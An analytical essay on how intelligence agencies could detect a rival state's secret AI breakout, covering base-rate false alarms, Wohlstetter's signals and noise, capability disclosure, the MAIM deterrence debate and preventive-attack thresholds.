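Because breakouts are rare, even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency watches 100 foreign AI projects, two of which are breakouts, and its method flags 90% of breakouts and 10% of harmless projects. On average, it will flag 1.8 breakouts and 9.8 harmless projects, so only about 16% of its alarms will be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the method would have to flag fewer than 2% of harmless projects.

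A second test helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. An independent test of the same accuracy, applied to the flagged projects, would leave about 1.6 real breakouts and one harmless project, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be real. An agency can therefore screen many projects with few resources and save its informants and best analysts for the few that look suspicious. Running the same image-recognition program on a second photograph of the same building would help much less, because the program would probably make the same mistake.

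But further checks take time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, examines whether an analyst should warn leaders at once or wait to learn more. The choice depends on how fast the crisis is changing as well as how strong the evidence is. An analyst who waits may warn too late, but leaders may stop listening if the warnings come too often.

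### Signals, noise and silence

Sometimes a government already has the evidence it needs and fails to recognise it. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack of 1941, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals from noise. A signal is a clue to what the adversary is going to do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around it. American agencies held many signals between them, but nobody at the centre put them together. Other clues pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed some reports, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them.

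A signal lost in noise is already in somebody's files, whereas a weak signature never reaches the observer. Evidence of a software breakout could easily be scattered across files, with a purchase notice in one office, a trade record in another and an informant's report in a third. Better collection would then only add more material to sort through.

The foreword to Wohlstetter's book warns of "a poverty of expectations", the habit of looking for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. Analysts used to counting chips may pay too little attention to a paper about a better training method, as the surprise over DeepSeek-R1 suggests.

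Analysts must also decide what to conclude when they find nothing. Each row of the table starts from a 2% probability and uses invented detection rates. The last row concerns a secret missile programme instead of a software breakout.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if the programme exists | Chance of seeing it if not | Probability after seeing it | Probability after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
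| Weak: a leak from a laboratory | 10% | 1% | 17% | 1.8% |
| Ambiguous: a new data centre | 60% | 50% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Strong: flight tests of a long-range missile | 95% | 1% | 66% | 0.1% |

A leak is valuable evidence, but the absence of one means very little. Even if ten independent searches, each with the same small chance of success, all found nothing, the probability would fall only to about 0.8%. Before 1991, Western agencies had found no sign of Iraq's electromagnetic separation effort, but this should have reassured them very little because they had a poor chance of finding one. The absence of missile tests, by contrast, nearly rules out an advanced missile programme.

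### Concealing and revealing a capability

Rivals also influence what observers see. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general orders an attack on the Soviet Union before it has told anyone about its Doomsday Machine, which will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to illustrate that a hidden capability deters no one. A state that wants its rivals to back down therefore has a reason to disclose what it can do.

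Some capabilities lose more of their value than others when disclosed. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a way of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may stop working once the enemy repairs the flaw. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union about this, the United States lost much of the ability and took years to recover some of it.

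If a state announced a secret capability without proving it, rivals would have little reason to believe the announcement. A state without the capability could say the same thing, so the likelihood ratio of the announcement is close to one.

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that disclosing a capability makes sense more often than earlier scholars thought, at least in a long peacetime competition. A state's choice depends on how unusual the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. Green and Long write that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the adversary may be unable to counter.

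Two cases from the early 1980s show how the decision to reveal a capability can depend on how easily an adversary could respond. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and changing their communications would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet air defence forces. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States also had a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret.

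By the same reasoning, a state would hide a collection of unknown flaws in foreign software, because its rivals could fix them soon after learning about them. It might be more willing to show that AI had made its targeting faster, because that is harder to counter. States therefore disclose a biased sample of what they can do, which is likely to leave out their best cyber capabilities.

A state can sometimes show what a capability does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s, French intelligence obtained documents showing much of what Soviet spies were collecting on Western technology. The United States allegedly used them to pass the Soviet Union false details about stealth aircraft while letting it know that stealth was real. Green and Long think this may have strengthened deterrence without helping the Soviets build a countermeasure. Part of the evidence comes from one of the campaign's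 main planners, who had an interest in calling it a success. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines the F-117 and three other American programmes as case studies.

A government could convincingly demonstrate a secret AI model's ability by having it solve a hard mathematical problem and publishing only the proof, which others could check without seeing the model. Unlike a boast, the proof would have a high likelihood ratio, because a state without a strong model would struggle to produce it. Rivals would still have to guess at the model's military uses.

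A weapon's appearance can make it seem stronger or weaker than it is. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet ships, with their missiles, guns and antennas in full view, looked more formidable than American ships, which kept their missiles inside the hull but had far better technology. Holmes also points out that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. States therefore have a military reason to accept some exposure, though cyber units can avoid most of it by practising indoors.

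### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state has less reason to disclose its progress if a rival might respond by attacking the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this kind of threat to deter dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would allow a rival to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems to be getting close, and call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter one another by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before the rival's project succeeded, so it would need to know how far the project had got.

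Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin with spying and could move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. It could then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power systems, strike the building with missiles, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They consider attack much easier than defence. Missiles can destroy any large data centre above ground, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. Spies could get into most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

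Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody destroys a data centre that only serves consumers. States that fear sabotage would also face ambiguous evidence. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would help an attacker hide sabotage. A government whose training run failed for ordinary reasons might therefore blame a rival.

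Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe one another well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, since better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data can matter as much.
- Progress may come in bursts that are too fast for spies or inspectors to follow.
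- Development takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites, which stretches an intelligence agency's resources.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, because an agency that can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and launch an attack. It might also miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond. If each government suspects that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to strike first.

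The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, concentrates on red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a rival must have to cross a red line to reach its goal, and that others must be able to see it do so. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. MIRI objects that a red line there would leave very little time to react. Laboratories can also approach a recursion gradually, automating a little more of their work each month without ever taking a step that seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A laboratory could even move towards a recursion without aiming for one, since a model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too.

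MIRI also finds the demand for inspections circular. A state would need inspections to monitor a red line and a credible threat of attack to get those inspections, but the threat would not be credible if the state could not already monitor the line. MIRI prefers earlier red lines, based on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These lines would be easier to monitor but would do less to stop a project small enough for satellites to miss.

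Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also say a threat doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Rivals seem reluctant to test this threat, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

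The comparison with cyberattacks answers only part of MIRI's objection. A vague threat can make a rival cautious, but a country whose power grid fails knows that something has happened, whereas a recursion in a foreign laboratory could begin without anyone outside noticing. A state could therefore be clear about its own red line and still not know whether a rival had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive about races in general, since states would fear a secret breakout even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and a graduated set of responses gives them options short of war. It is still unclear whether an open policy of sabotage would make attacks on harmless projects more common, because there is no experience with such a policy.

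Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more optimistic than Arnold about detection. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he expects that China would have time to notice an American project accelerating over months or years. A large algorithmic breakthrough might still catch China unawares, but that would surprise him because progress has been fairly steady.

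MAIM requires more than noticing the project. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that MAIM accurately describes what states will do. The figures are personal judgements, and Delaney acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

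His argument about detection also depends on American laboratories having weak security. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate, so MAIM might restrain an American project more than a Chinese one. Delaney points out that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want American companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that China could keep monitoring them. Weaker security would also make it easier for China to steal the models.

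### Preventive attack without proof

The danger of acting on weak evidence predates AI. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in new military power and a rival that can attack before the investment pays off. If the rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of attack deters the state from investing and there is no war. If the investment can remain hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

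Neither government can avoid the problem with a simple rule. Secret programmes would become more attractive if the rival never attacked on suspicion, but a rival that always did would sometimes attack states that had no programme. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified partly with weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, shows how much harm such a mistake can do.

How much evidence a government demands depends on what it thinks is at stake. Let p be the probability that a breakout is under way, s the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss if it succeeded, and C the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. An attack appears worthwhile if

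p > C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose an attack would cause the attacker 10 units of harm and have a 50% chance of stopping a breakout that would cause it 100. The attack is then justified only if the probability of a breakout is above 20%. A single alarm that raises the probability to 16% would not justify the attack, but a second independent alarm that raises it to 62% would. Now suppose that leaders believe a breakout would end their country's independence, and put the harm at 1,000 units. The threshold falls to 2%, the analyst's starting probability, so a government that expected slightly more harm would attack with no evidence.

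These numbers are again invented, and the formula leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. It still supports using a ladder, because spying or slowing down a training run does less harm than a missile strike, so a state can justify it on weaker evidence. The formula also shows that a government should want much better evidence before launching an attack that would probably fail. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them.

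Greater openness prevents war in Debs and Monteiro's model, but it can also make a technology race less safe. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models competitors who may cut back on safety in order to win. Once they learn one another's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is large but may take far greater risks if they are nearly level. Public information makes the race safer on the whole, except when even a small lead is likely to decide it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a race to superintelligence to be highly decisive, so openness could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack while encouraging both sides to neglect safety.

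### Using AI to watch and to hide

AI is most useful to analysts when they have too much material to read. It can translate documents, search satellite images and compare trade records, which should help them find relevant evidence. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, according to Allison and Herzog. But searching more material also produces more false alarms. On a platform that publishes 25,000 purchase notices a day, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless notices would produce about 250 false alarms daily.

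Predicting what a rival will do is harder. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed the field for an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found no AI system that could reliably forecast major geopolitical events, despite some reported successes, including predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasting is difficult because such events are rare and inconsistently recorded, which leaves little data for a model to learn from, and because leaders may act on impulse or hide their intentions. The researchers saw more promise in using AI to track warning signs and to suggest what might follow a sudden shock.

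AI models have improved greatly since that review in April 2025, but they still have no record of past software breakouts to learn from. They also help little with an ambiguous sign unless they can find another fact that favors one explanation over the others. Anyone hiding progress can also use AI to fake documents and photographs, which makes each piece of evidence less reliable.

Allison and Herzog simulated a contest between hiders, who secretly pursue nuclear weapons, and watchers, who try to detect them, and gave each side a score. The hiders' score starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120 as AI and other tools make secret work easier. The watchers' score starts at 50 and rises in steps, because monitoring has often improved after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. The chance of detecting a secret attempt depends on the gap between the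 scores and never falls below 10%.

In the ordinary case, watchers gain five points in year three and four points in year seven. In the ambitious case, they gain 12 points in year one, 10 in year three and 10 in year six, and also get better at combining evidence. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected nuclear breakout in ten years. In the last two columns, more states attempt a breakout as hiding gets easier, up to four times as many.

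| Doubling time of hiders' tools | Ordinary monitoring | Ambitious monitoring | Ordinary monitoring, more attempts | Ambitious monitoring, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in monitoring almost removes the risk when hiders improve slowly, but does much less when they improve fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case, governments would gain more from controlling the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb. They also find that in this case, upgrading monitoring two years earlier reduces risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

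The results depend heavily on the scores Allison and Herzog chose. Even with ambitious monitoring, the watchers reach only 82 points, while the hiders can approach 120, so the hiders win any fast race by assumption. Watchers also improve in a few steps while AI helps hiders continuously, so we cannot use the simulation to determine which side AI will help more. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because the change would only cut a well-hidden programme's chance of escaping detection from 90% to 85%. In their interactive version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, they describe the model as a conceptual framework and not a forecast.

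A similar model of software breakouts might favour watchers less. The nuclear model caps the hiders' score because even a superb AI designer needs physical material to make a bomb. A state that only wants better software does not need uranium or plutonium, and much of its activity would look civilian even if watchers could see it.

AI could help more with that ambiguity if it had access to the site. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in a proposal they call speculative, that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code and commands, then report only whether the site was creating a forbidden kind of model. Human inspectors, by contrast, might remember or leak other secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting program, and the inspected government would have to give it access to everything relevant.
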